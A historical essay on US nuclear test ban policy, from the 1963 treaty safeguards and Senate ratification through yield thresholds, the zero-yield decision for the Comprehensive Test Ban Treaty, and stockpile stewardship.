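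Senators therefore asked each of the other chiefs whether he would have backed the treaty if the negotiators had not already initialled it, and Time reported their answers. General Earle Wheeler of the Army said he would probably have reached the same decision. General David Shoup of the Marines had favoured initialling it, and Admiral David McDonald of the Navy said the initialling had not been decisive. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force thought he would have been against the treaty. LeMay's support seems to have depended at least as much on the treaty already being initialled as on the safeguards. However, *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, describes all the chiefs as basing their support on continued underground testing.

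Other officers opposed the treaty outright. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, told a closed hearing that it was "not in the best interests of the U.S." He doubted that the United States could or would keep its nuclear superiority under the treaty. Two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, General Nathan Twining and Admiral Arthur Radford, had strong doubts too.

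Weapons scientists disagreed about the treaty, and two of the three current or former directors of the Livermore laboratory who took public positions opposed it. Edward Teller, a developer of the hydrogen bomb, told senators that signing had been a mistake and that ratifying would be a much greater one. He argued mainly that the United States could not perfect a missile defence without atmospheric tests. The chiefs, who had little enthusiasm for the ban, had written that the American system did not depend on such tests. Harold Brown, by then the Pentagon's head of research, disagreed with Teller. An account by the Federation of American Scientists lists John Foster, Livermore's director at the time, and Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, among the main opposing witnesses. The federation sent two witnesses of its own to discuss missile defence and the treaty's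 political importance.

The White House had expected Teller's opposition. Smith (1963), in *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11*, records that on 30 July Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, suggested polling Nobel Prize winners, whom he expected to favour the treaty by a wide margin. Senators with no scientific training still had to choose between experts. When Thomas Kuchel, a California Republican, asked the Nobel laureate Willard Libby how he would decide in a senator's place, Libby said he would have to make up his own mind.

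The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1. Time described the margin as less decisive than it looked, because several senators in the majority reserved the right to change their minds, and the lone dissenter, Russell Long of Louisiana, said he would probably vote yes if the administration resolved certain doubts.

The Armed Services Committee's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee reached a much more negative conclusion. Its chairman, John Stennis of Mississippi, had been holding hearings on test bans since September 1962, all the recent ones in secret. The subcommittee's report found "serious—perhaps even formidable" military and technical disadvantages. Stennis announced the forthcoming report on 6 September, in a Senate speech that the record prints as *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications* (1963), and said that he would vote no. He and the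 chiefs agreed that the treaty had military disadvantages, but he found nothing in it to outweigh them, whereas the chiefs were willing to count a quarrel between Moscow and Beijing as an offsetting benefit.

### Jackson asks for it in writing

Henry Jackson of Washington sat on both the Armed Services Committee and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and other senators deferred to him on nuclear weapons. In July he would not tell McCone how he meant to vote. He was furious with McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, over the TFX fighter, and McCone thought this alone might turn him against the treaty.

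After Taylor testified, Jackson submitted a resolution requiring the chiefs to state in writing what each safeguard would take. He said senators could not vote intelligently without this information, and the Armed Services Committee quickly adopted the resolution. Taylor and Gilpatric each replied to Russell, the committee's chairman, on 23 August. Taylor wrote in general terms because the chiefs needed more study to settle specific standards and programmes.

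Gilpatric added a top secret annex. In *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense*, he told Russell that the number of underground tests planned for the year looked somewhat low, now that the programme also had to cover needs arising from the ban on atmospheric tests. Money for the existing plan was already in bills before Congress. He also said that the American system could identify a 5-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere over the Soviet Union or China with a probability of 60 to 90 percent. In the least favourable remote areas of the world, the explosion would have to be 200 to 500 kilotons.

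He explained why such numbers need careful interpretation. If the system had a three-in-four chance of identifying a test of a given size, a country that cheated at that size would still have a one-in-four chance of escaping. To raise that chance to three in four, it would have to set off a much smaller explosion, from which it would learn less. Gilpatric said that extra ground stations could reduce the detectable size in remote areas to a few kilotons, and that a satellite to provide data for a space-based system was due for launch that autumn.

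His public letter to Russell also gave an assurance that the rules for underground tests would be no "more restrictive than the spirit of the treaty limitations." Two days earlier McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had told White House staff that the success of treaties depended on their "artful interpretation". He wanted to leave the definition of an underground test vague because nobody knew what tests the country would need in ten years. The administration was thus preparing to interpret the treaty loosely before the Senate had approved it.

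Nobody had a firm idea of the cost. McNamara told senators that staying ready to test would cost $200 million. On the day of the vote, Representative Craig Hosmer of California sent Kennedy a much larger estimate. *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital* (Hosmer, 1963) called for $1 billion for facilities and equipment and about $250 million a year to run them. The figures are not directly comparable, as Hosmer also counted laboratories, detection and a second underground test site. He made his best point by quoting Kennedy's earlier rejection of something the president had now promised to do. In March 1962, Kennedy had said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for tests that might never happen, and that the government had found this "impossible of execution."

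Some people who wanted disarmament disliked the package for the opposite reason. Hosmer cited a letter to a newspaper in which the physicist Leo Szilard argued that a vigorous underground programme would probably make the treaty harm the cause of peace. The Soviets may have felt misled as well. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of 21 August, which survives in Taylor's papers, an aide who signed himself W.Y.S. wrote that Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson had suggested a tacit understanding under which the United States would hold back on underground tests unless the Soviets overdid theirs. According to one record the aide had seen, Thompson had already told the Soviets this; according to another, he only could tell them. If he had told them, the aide thought, they must regard the safeguards as "a low blow."

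### Kennedy's letter

On 9 September the Senate's party leaders, Democrat Mike Mansfield and Republican Everett Dirksen, visited Kennedy and suggested that he restate his policy to calm senators' fears. Kennedy replied the next day in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), which gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Dirksen read the letter to the Senate on 11 September.

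| Kennedy's assurance | The chiefs' safeguard | Other worry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Underground testing will go on vigorously, with the necessary funds | Underground testing | |
| 2. The country will stay ready to resume the banned tests | Readiness | |
| 3. Detection facilities will expand and improve as required | Monitoring | |
| 4. The treaty does not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war | | Eisenhower's reservation |
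| 5. The United States will act if anyone uses Cuba to get round the treaty | | Soviet forces in Cuba |
| 6. East Germany gains no recognition by signing | | Status of East Germany |
| 7. Weapons laboratories will stay strong, and strategic forces able to retaliate after a surprise attack | Laboratories | Declining military effort |
| 8. Work on peaceful nuclear explosions will continue | | The ban on peaceful explosions in the atmosphere |

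Half of Kennedy's assurances restate the chiefs' safeguards, but not word for word. The chiefs had asked for "aggressive" testing, and Kennedy promised that testing would go forward "vigorously and diligently" until a more comprehensive treaty became possible, a hope the chiefs had not expressed. On monitoring, the chiefs had asked for knowledge of Soviet and Chinese nuclear work in general, but Kennedy referred only to detecting violations of the treaty. He gave no dates, numbers of tests or sums of money for any of the four, which left later governments to decide how much was enough.

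Most of the other assurances were easy for Kennedy to give. Former President Eisenhower had endorsed the treaty on the understanding that the United States alone would decide which weapons to use against aggression. Kennedy could agree at once, because government lawyers already read the treaty that way. Barry Goldwater demanded a Soviet withdrawal from Cuba, but Kennedy promised only to respond if someone used the island to circumvent the treaty. McCone had warned in July that outlawing peaceful nuclear explosions would almost certainly turn the Atomic Energy Commission against the treaty. Kennedy promised to keep developing them underground and to seek international agreement if a constructive use in the atmosphere turned up.

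In his seventh assurance, Kennedy promised forces that could survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. This addressed the fear of euphoria, which none of the chiefs' four safeguards fully covered.

### How many votes the package moved

No systematic count of senators' intentions from before and after the package seems to survive, only scattered estimates. In late July Clinton Anderson of New Mexico told McCone that Jackson, Stuart Symington and Russell would all support the treaty, though Jackson was noncommittal at dinner the same evening. Just after Taylor testified in August, Time wrote that two thirds of the Senate would almost certainly vote yes, and in early September, before Kennedy's letter, it still wrote that he seemingly had the votes. On 19 September, Willis Robertson of Virginia complained in the Congressional Record (1963) about a newspaper article that said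 all but five senators would support the treaty, which nineteen voted against five days later.

The treaty passed with fourteen votes to spare, so Kennedy's letter decided the result only if it won over at least fifteen senators. That is unlikely if a two-thirds majority had seemed likely for weeks.

The chiefs' support is a more likely explanation for the outcome. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, credit the vote to Kennedy's lobbying and the chiefs' "grudging endorsement", which they say he secured by agreeing to underground testing and more money for the laboratories. Fifteen senators could plausibly have abandoned the treaty if the country's top officers had called it dangerous, though nobody can check this because every estimate of a safe majority dates from after the chiefs had agreed.

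There was also demand for such a ban before the safeguards were written. In May 1963 Thomas Dodd of Connecticut and other senators introduced a resolution calling for an agreement to end all tests that contaminated the atmosphere or the oceans. The United States was to stop such tests even if the Soviets refused. Kennedy, who had an interest in saying so, described the resolution as having wide bipartisan support.

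Fallout gave senators a reason to support the treaty that had nothing to do with the military balance, and those persuaded by it had little need for a safeguards package. Vance Hartke explained his yes vote on 11 September, in a debate printed as *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). He cited Kennedy's assurances about underground testing and readiness, then said that ending the tests might save infants from death and crippling, and that the treaty would have served a useful purpose even if it lasted only a day.

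Others thought the treaty had gone too far to stop. A senator who spoke shortly before Stennis on 6 September complained that 86 nations had already rushed to sign and that he felt "blackjacked" into approval. He acknowledged the administration's assurances but said he would reluctantly vote yes because rejection could destroy America's claim to moral leadership.

The letter may have been more useful against reservations. Kennedy wanted none, to avoid renegotiating the treaty with the Soviets and the British. Dodd submitted proposed understandings the same day Dirksen read the letter. Kennedy's statement on Cuba let a nervous senator join the large majority against Goldwater's reservation and still tell voters that the president had dealt with the matter.

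Dirksen is hard to classify. Kennedy had courted Republicans from the start. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records that he wanted the committee's senior Republican, Bourke Hickenlooper, to attend the signing in Moscow with its chairman, J. William Fulbright. If they did not go, he preferred to send no senators. Burr and Montford also describe Kennedy lobbying doubtful Republicans. Dirksen's support therefore mattered, but he had helped request the letter that he then read out. He was probably looking for something to show his colleagues, or for a respectable reason to vote yes himself, and in either case he was already close to supporting the treaty.

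The safeguards did little to persuade the senators who distrusted the treaty most. Frank Lausche of Ohio listed many agreements that Moscow had broken, predicted that the treaty would pass, and said he would vote against it. Stennis, who had heard more secret testimony than almost anyone, voted no, as did Russell, to whom the administration had sent its most detailed promises.

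## Drawing the line between banned tests and permitted research

Kennedy could promise vigorous underground testing in 1963 because that year's treaty did not ban it. The line between forbidden tests and permitted research determines how much the laboratories stand to lose, and so how much they and their supporters want in return. Negotiators drew that line by the location of the test in 1963, by the size of the explosion in 1974 and by the kind of event in 1996. The 1996 treaty bans every nuclear explosion but not every experiment on nuclear weapons.

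### By place and by size

Banning tests by location was a fallback after talks on a total ban stalled. According to an official history released by the LBJ Library (2025), the United States and Britain proposed in April 1963 to police a total ban with seven automatic seismic stations and seven on-site inspections a year. Khrushchev had offered two or three inspections, but the Soviet Union withdrew that offer after signing the limited treaty.

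This line was fairly easy to check, since an explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris across borders. It also left the laboratories free to test very large weapons underground. In November 1971 the United States legally carried out its largest underground test, Cannikin, beneath an Alaskan island to try out a warhead for missile defence. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010) puts the yield at slightly less than five megatons. That is more than 300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

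In 1965 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency studied a ban on underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, a limit based on the shock a test produced instead of its yield. Its analysts thought this would favour countries that already had long testing experience. The Atomic Energy Commission objected that it would seriously inhibit American tests, and President Johnson never gave the proposal much attention.

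The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 was much looser. Moscow had wanted a comprehensive ban, but according to Burr, Nixon wanted an agreement to sign at his summit with Leonid Brezhnev, and the two governments negotiated the TTBT in a hurry. *Unfinished Business*, Johnson's (2009) history of the test ban negotiations, quotes two diplomats who were critical of the treaty. John Edmonds, who later led Britain's test ban delegation, said the limit did not seriously restrict weapons development. Alva Myrdal of Sweden called the treaty a "disgraceful conspiracy between the two superpowers".

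A size limit is also harder to check than a ban by place, because monitors must measure an explosion as well as detect it. Even a bomb's designers can mispredict its yield, as they did at Bikini in 1954. The two governments therefore negotiated an oral understanding about slight, unintended breaches. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft told American agencies to draw no distinction between planned and actual yields. Disputes over Soviet cheating still continued into the 1980s.

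### Carter and the hundred-pound experiments

President Carter thought the 150-kiloton limit too high to restrain anyone and wanted to ban tests of every size. Talks with the Soviet Union and Britain opened in Geneva in October 1977. Department of Defense records show that the Joint Chiefs had already returned to the 1963 safeguards in July, advising more emphasis on Safeguard B (the laboratories) and Safeguard D (monitoring) if a ban came about. Without underground tests, they argued, the laboratories' other work would become critical to keeping a working deterrent.

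During the first year the Soviets moved towards the Western position on verification and offered to suspend peaceful explosions. As agreement became more likely, opposition in Washington grew. Opponents in the Energy Department and among the Joint Chiefs argued that the Soviets could cheat with small tests, and pressed for a lower size limit instead of a total ban. Their argument had some merit, since the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing* concluded that the United States could verify a total ban only above certain yields. The threshold was very low at the existing Soviet sites, but the paper also considered concealed tests in earthquake zones or under remote oceans. It expected the fear of getting caught to deter Soviet leaders unless the need was urgent.

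The laboratories objected for a different reason, saying they needed occasional tests to stay confident in the weapons already built. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* describes a White House meeting in May 1978 where General David Jones said the chiefs believed a comprehensive ban was not in the American interest at that time. He cited verification and the laboratory directors' doubts about reliability. He acknowledged that the directors had been asked about a permanent ban, and participants agreed to find out what the directors thought of a temporary one.

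Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests*, an article on the administration's "cold feet", describes this shift in emphasis from Soviet compliance to the reliability of American warheads. The shift made Carter's position harder. More seismic stations and inspections could ease worries about compliance, and Moscow was giving ground on verification, but no Soviet concession could show that an ageing American warhead would work.

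Carter tried to win over his opponents by weakening the ban. He proposed that it last five years, then cut this to three, with a Senate vote before any renewal. He also agreed to permit underground experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds of TNT, roughly one three-hundred-thousandth of the Hiroshima yield, partly to keep weapons scientists in practice.

The compromise pleased almost nobody. The House Armed Services Committee called it "the worst of both the political and military worlds". Johnson reports that the British were disappointed and the Russians cynical, and that campaigners would not endorse a ban that allowed small explosions. The exemption made Carter's treaty harder to defend and did not answer the laboratories' main objection. It could not have done much for reliability, judging by a 1995 study which found that even tests hundreds of times larger gave little information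 about whether a warhead would work.

The talks adjourned in November 1980, after Ronald Reagan's election, and the United States formally withdrew in 1982. By the time the talks adjourned, Carter also faced crises in Iran and Afghanistan, and Britain's new prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wanted to test a warhead for the Trident missile. But domestic resistance had arisen before these problems. Medalia writes that Carter pulled back when agreement seemed near, giving in to arguments that the country needed tests to maintain old weapons and develop new ones.

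### Fifteen tests and then a halt

Congress imposed the next American limit in 1992, after the Cold War had ended and Moscow and Paris had suspended testing. Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell sponsored a law that barred American tests until July 1993. According to Clinton's 1997 message to the Senate, the law then allowed no more than 15 tests, including three for Britain, and only to maintain the safety and reliability of existing warheads. After 30 September 1996 all testing was to stop unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush signed the law in October 1992. It was part of a spending act that funded other programmes he supported, according to Spring (1999) in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*.

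The law limited both the number and the purpose of tests. It allowed the laboratories a last series to settle open questions and gave supporters of a ban a date for the end of testing. The laboratories conducted none of the 15 permitted tests. In July 1993 Clinton accepted that more tests would have some benefits for safety and reliability, but decided that they would undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to resume testing. The 1996 end date remained and became the target for finishing the CTBT.

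### Five nuclear powers and five thresholds

Negotiations on the CTBT began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that then had 38 member states. The five recognised nuclear powers talked privately about what they called "activities not prohibited", which included very small nuclear explosions. Johnson, who reported from Geneva at the time, gives the sizes that each was understood to want:

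| State | Largest explosion it wanted to permit, in TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms (4 pounds) |
| Britain | about 45 kilograms (100 pounds) |
| Russia | 10 tons |
| France | 100 to 300 tons |
| China | no stated figure, but perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a threshold |

The United States described its position as a comprehensive ban with zero yield. It had chosen 1.8 kilograms because it already used that figure to judge whether a warhead was safe in an accident, and it regarded the figure as a margin for error rather than a threshold. China publicly opposed any nuclear yield in military tests but wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions. France had not yet perfected its computer simulations, which helps explain why it asked for so much more than the United States.

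Britain and France also proposed an exemption for tests in "exceptional circumstances" to check a weapon's safety, perhaps once every five or ten years. The United States suggested letting countries leave the treaty easily after ten years, which resembled Carter's temporary ban. The non-nuclear states unanimously opposed the safety tests, and the United States' own allies condemned its exit proposal. The United States dropped that proposal in January 1995, and Britain and France dropped theirs in April.

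Timing made a compromise on small explosions harder. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all members except the five nuclear powers renounce nuclear weapons, was due for renewal in the spring of 1995. According to Johnson, in mid-1994 many negotiators would have accepted tiny explosions to finish the test ban before then. The nuclear powers could not agree on a size limit, and France, Britain and China were in no hurry. In May 1995 the NPT's members extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers promised "utmost restraint" in testing. China tested a weapon four days later, and in June France announced up to eight more tests.

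That same month, Defense Secretary William Perry acknowledged that Washington was considering thresholds as high as several hundred tons. The Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs wanted 500 tons as a compromise between zero and the kiloton that some officials had originally sought. Robert Bell, who handled arms control for the National Security Council, supported it as a way to end the dispute among the nuclear powers. The Energy Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed it. Thomas Graham, who had led the American delegation at the NPT conference, said that such a threshold would be "a serious breach of trust".

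### The JASON study and the choice of zero

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, what small tests would contribute. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, reviewed each type of warhead that the United States planned to keep. They had high confidence in all of them, based on more than 1,000 tests, about 150 of them on modern types in the previous 20 years. They then considered what further tests of various sizes would add:

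- Below 4 pounds, they found no persuasive case that tests could detect small changes in how well a warhead would perform. The tests could confirm that a warhead was safe in an accident, but the arsenal did not need this.
- Up to 100 tons, a test would give a partial and possibly misleading indication of performance.
- At about 500 tons, tests could add to confidence in warheads that the laboratories had modified or rebuilt. But the tests would have to continue indefinitely, because the rebuilt weapons themselves would need testing.
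- Above about 10 kilotons, tests could help to certify the repair of a really serious defect. The group did not expect one, and thought the supreme interests clause would suffice if one appeared.

These findings badly weakened the case for a compromise. Other countries might have tolerated very small tests, but those had little value for the American stockpile. The 500-ton tests were useful only if they continued indefinitely, and Drell and colleagues wrote that allowing them would amount to converting the comprehensive ban into a threshold treaty. They ranked such tests below a strong programme to maintain warheads without testing. However, they assumed that the United States would not develop new warhead designs. A country that wanted new designs, or had conducted fewer tests, might value small tests more. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an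 environmental group, warned that explosions of 100 to 200 tons could help in developing new weapons.

The government released the study's conclusions on 4 August 1995. On 10 August France, facing boycotts and demonstrations over its planned tests, accepted a ban without low-yield exemptions. The next day Clinton (1995), in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, committed the United States to "a true zero yield" ban, with safeguards that included a programme to replace testing. Johnson gives much of the credit to public pressure, including more than 35,000 letters and messages to the government. She coordinated Greenpeace's test ban campaign until 1992, so she may be inclined to rate such pressure highly. But the laboratories were also divided, because some of their scientists stood to gain from the well-funded replacement programme.

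### What each threshold costs

Zero yield was the easiest limit to defend abroad. Any higher limit would have let the five countries that had already carried out some 2,000 tests continue with small ones while everyone else gave up testing. Raising the limit would have made the exemption more useful to the laboratories, but other countries would have resented it more.

Any very low limit, including zero, is hard to verify. When he announced his decision, Clinton admitted that American monitoring could not detect very low-yield tests with high confidence, and he promised research to improve it. Allowing 4 pounds would not have solved this, because distant instruments could not distinguish a legal 4-pound explosion from an illegal 40-pound one. Drell and colleagues noted that any very low limit would require cooperative monitoring at the test site. Zero does simplify the judgement when monitors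 detect something, because they need only show that an explosion was nuclear, not that it exceeded a limit such as 500 tons.

The remaining disagreement is about explosions too small to detect. Clinton told the Senate in 1997 that there were several conceivable ways to evade the ban, but he still called the treaty "effectively verifiable", arguing that undetected tests would not undermine American deterrence. A National Academy of Sciences panel broadly agreed in 2002, concluding that adversaries could not significantly advance their weapons through tests below the threshold of detection. Spring, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, held that a ban on tests the monitoring system could not detect was not verifiable. That is literally true, but whether it justifies rejecting the treaty depends on what a cheat could learn from such tests, and the panel's finding supports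 Clinton's position on that.

### What zero yield permits

Zero yield does not mean that experiments can release no nuclear energy. A power reactor sustains a chain reaction and is legal, because it does not explode. The official American analysis of the treaty's main obligations, reprinted in FAS's *Article I*, lists weapons research that the United States considers legal. Besides computer simulation and subcritical experiments, the main kinds are:

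- Hydrodynamic experiments, which use conventional explosives to study how materials behave under extreme pressure. Many use a substitute for the nuclear material.
- Laser fusion, in which lasers or particle beams make tiny pellets of fuel release nuclear energy inside a vessel that contains it. The United States had declared in 1975, at an NPT conference, that this did not count as a nuclear explosive device.
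- Experiments with special reactors that produce short bursts of radiation, and with machines that deliver intense pulses of electrical power.

The United States also considers itself free to design, build and modify nuclear weapons, and even to prepare for a test, so long as it does not explode them. Germany and Sweden wanted to outlaw preparations, and Iran proposed closing the test sites. The United States opposed both ideas. It argued that preparations were hard to define, and it wanted to stay able to resume testing if it ever left the treaty. Keeping that ability was one of Clinton's safeguards. Indonesia's attempt to ban computer simulation also failed. Non-nuclear states complained that these freedoms favoured countries with advanced laboratories.

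### Why the treaty does not define an explosion

The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Australia proposed this wording, which comes from the 1963 treaty, in March 1995. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The American government decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. But according to Johnson, early in the talks the United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted enough ambiguity to continue low-yield tests. China at first demanded precise definitions, fearing that more advanced countries would exploit any loophole.

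India's attempt shows how hard it was to write a definition. In June 1995 it proposed banning any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material with explosives "or other means". This would have outlawed laser fusion, which India wanted to develop. By Johnson's reading, it would also have permitted peaceful explosions, which India said it opposed. Western diplomats derided the text, and nobody took up India's invitation to improve it.

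The zero-yield rule therefore rests on what governments said about the treaty. Britain stated in September 1995 that the ban should cover explosions with any release of nuclear energy, "no matter how small". China dropped its own wording in March 1996, when there seemed to be a common understanding that Australia's text meant zero yield. Russia, angry about the American decision, took longer to accept zero yield. Its ambassador, Grigori Berdennikov, said in May 1996 that the treaty would ban any nuclear explosion in any environment, forever and "without any 'thresholds'".

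Russia and China publicly accepted zero yield. But their statements do not define when a release of nuclear energy becomes an explosion, so a government could sincerely endorse zero and still permit experiments that another would call tests. Until 1995, the United States had treated a yield of 1.8 kilograms as zero. Russia had also wanted to keep the 1963 treaty's list of places where testing was banned and add "underground" to it. Some negotiators suspected that it hoped to exempt small explosions inside reinforced buildings. The final text avoids that loophole by naming no places.

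### Allegations against Russia and China

Press reports in the late 1990s claimed that Russia might have held low-yield tests at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. According to other reports that Medalia cites, American reviews of the data attributed the events to earthquakes. In 2019, at least part of the American intelligence community concluded that Russia was conducting very low-yield tests. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal, citing a State Department report, reported that China might be doing the same. In a podcast listed in Arms Control Wonk's collection of specialist commentary, *The return of nuclear testing?*, Jeffrey Lewis and Anne Pellegrino objected that this was "not quite what the report actually says".

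The charges became more specific in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, accused China of secret low-yield tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, which means setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. If so, one would expect weak seismic signals, which makes the accusation difficult to confirm or refute from a distance.

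Satellite images do not settle the matter either. Lewis reported worrying levels of activity at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites in 2023, but countries also use such sites for legal subcritical experiments, and preparations for a very small nuclear explosion can look much the same from above. Without inspectors on the ground, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a country is doing permitted research, violating the ban, or interpreting the zero-yield standard differently.

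The difference between subcritical experiments and small nuclear explosions matters more since President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries in late 2025. If Russia and China are conducting only subcritical experiments, the United States already matches them, but if they are setting off small nuclear explosions, the order could mean abandoning zero yield. Trevithick (2026) reported in October, in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, that the United States had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise the kind of muffled nuclear test it accuses China of conducting.

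## Stockpile stewardship as a substitute for testing

President Clinton's zero-yield decision of August 1995 barred the weapons laboratories from every kind of nuclear test, including experiments with a yield equivalent to four pounds of TNT, which Los Alamos had wanted to keep. In return, he promised them stockpile stewardship, a programme to maintain old warheads without tests. This programme was the largest concession he made for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. It went ahead even though the Senate rejected the treaty.

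### The six safeguards

Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate Transmitting the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty With Documentation*, repeated the six safeguards he had announced two years earlier. Officials refer to them by letter:

- A: a science-based stewardship programme to ensure high confidence in the stockpile, including "a broad range of effective and continuing experimental programs".
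- B: modern laboratories, with research that attracts weapons scientists and keeps them.
- C: the basic capability to resume banned tests if the treaty ceases to bind the United States.
- D: research to improve monitoring of the treaty.
- E: intelligence on nuclear arsenals and weapons programmes worldwide.
- F: an understanding that the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy could no longer certify a critical type of warhead.

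Safeguard B repeats the Joint Chiefs' 1963 wording almost exactly. Safeguard C comes from their demand for readiness to test "promptly", which President Ford reduced to a "basic capability" in 1976. Safeguards D and E were a single safeguard until the Senate split it in 1990, and Safeguard F was new.

Safeguard A replaces the chiefs' first demand, which was underground testing. The 1990 version, which the Congressional Research Service reprints, promised "effective and continuing underground nuclear test programs". Clinton's version kept the words "effective and continuing" but replaced the tests with experiments.

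None of the six safeguards mentions the factories that make warheads. Senator Fred Thompson, whose state of Tennessee has one of them, raised this at a hearing in October 1997, printed as the U.S. Senate's *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997). James Schlesinger, a former defence and energy secretary, told him that the country could not currently replace the plutonium parts of its warheads, because the Colorado plant that made them had closed in 1989. A laboratory could therefore find a worn-out part and have no way to replace it. A promise to maintain the factories had been unnecessary in 1963, when they were making thousands of warheads.

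### What the laboratory directors agreed to

Clinton said in 1995 that the Energy Secretary and the directors of the three weapons laboratories had assured him that stewardship could maintain the deterrent without tests, but the directors had been more cautious than he suggested.

Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos at the time, later described the negotiations in *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, recorded for Voices of the Manhattan Project. In the spring of 1995, the laboratory directors met Energy Department and military leaders in Omaha at the headquarters of Strategic Command, which operates the long-range nuclear forces. They reviewed what the laboratories could learn from tests of each size. Hecker thought one-kiloton tests would do most of what the existing arsenal needed, and that the benefits fell at 500 tons and again at 100. He recalls that most participants favoured a limit of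 a few hundred tons.

General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then called the directors to the Pentagon and asked whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing stockpile safe and reliable. Hecker replied that he could not honestly say yes, but he also could not promise the weapons would stay safe and reliable without tests. Hecker believes that if the directors had said they must test, Shalikashvili would have recommended testing to the president.

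Hecker also worried about his successors. He said it would be hard for a future director to tell a president, unprompted, that he had lost confidence in a warhead. He credited Shalikashvili with the solution of making the government ask the directors every year whether they still had confidence in the warheads.

In the first week of August, two Energy Department officials called Hecker to tell him that the president had chosen zero yield and to ask whether he would support it. One was Victor Reis, who ran the department's weapons programmes and had designed stewardship with the laboratories. Hecker said he would support the decision, but that he was not a proponent of the treaty and did not want to be presented as one.

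This is Hecker's own recollection, and some people had accused him of selling out. But it matches his September 1997 letter to Senator Jon Kyl, which the U.S. Senate printed with the hearing. In it, he said the laboratories "could not guarantee" the stockpile indefinitely without testing. When senators asked Reis in writing what the directors had told the White House, he described a much weaker assurance than the one Clinton had described. He said the directors had called stewardship the best chance of maintaining the stockpile under a ban, assuming sustained support.

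Their support came with several conditions:

- Money had to arrive on time and keep coming. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, called a lack of "timely and sustained support" his greatest concern.
- The new tools had to be ready before the people with test experience retired. Reis expected most of them to be gone in about ten years, just as the warheads reached the end of their design lives.
- The president had to be willing to use safeguard F. Tarter wanted this unless every missile and bomber had a second type of warhead as a backup.
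- The assurance covered existing designs. Tarter thought it unlikely that he could certify an entirely new warhead that nobody had tested.

Schlesinger thought the government had asked the laboratories the wrong question. It had asked how best to sustain confidence in the weapons under a ban, and they had proposed a vigorous programme. If it had asked how to maximise confidence, they would have recommended periodic tests. He was right about the question. Hecker similarly said that testing was the easiest way to keep weapons reliable, but that the president had to weigh other things too.

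Nobody was going to restore the old rate of testing, so the practical alternative to stewardship was an occasional test. Hecker preferred to have good scientists and no tests, because he feared that a laboratory relying on occasional tests would become the "Jiffy Lube of the nuclear weapons business", able to do routine maintenance but not to diagnose problems.

The laboratories' future also became more secure. In May 1994 Clinton had ordered a review of federal laboratories meant to cut costs. On 25 September 1995, six weeks after the zero-yield announcement, *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories* (Clinton, 1995) concluded that all three weapons laboratories were essential and called for stable funding. Reis, meanwhile, took Hecker with him to Congress to seek a larger budget. According to Hecker, Reis reasoned that if politicians wanted both a ban and reliable bombs, "That is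 going to cost them."

### How stewardship replaces a test

A modern warhead explodes in two stages. In the first, called the primary, conventional explosives crush a hollow plutonium core, known as a pit, until it starts a nuclear chain reaction. A little tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, boosts this explosion. The energy of the primary then sets off the secondary, which supplies most of the yield. A full test showed whether the whole sequence worked. Under stewardship, scientists examine the sequence in pieces, and Reis explained this approach to the senators by comparing a warhead to a car.

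Stockpile stewardship starts with surveillance. Every year the military sends back samples of each type of warhead, and technicians take them apart to look for corrosion, cracks and other changes. Tritium decays by about 5 percent a year, so it has to be topped up regularly. Plutonium gives off heat and radiation, which can degrade the materials around it.

If technicians find a defect, scientists have to decide whether it matters. They can check the electrical system exactly by flying real weapons with dummy nuclear parts. They can also blow up a mock primary, with another metal in place of the plutonium, and X-ray it as it implodes. They can study samples of old plutonium in subcritical experiments under the Nevada desert. They cannot reproduce the nuclear explosion, so they create similar temperatures and pressures with lasers and electrical machines and use the measurements to check computer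 calculations.

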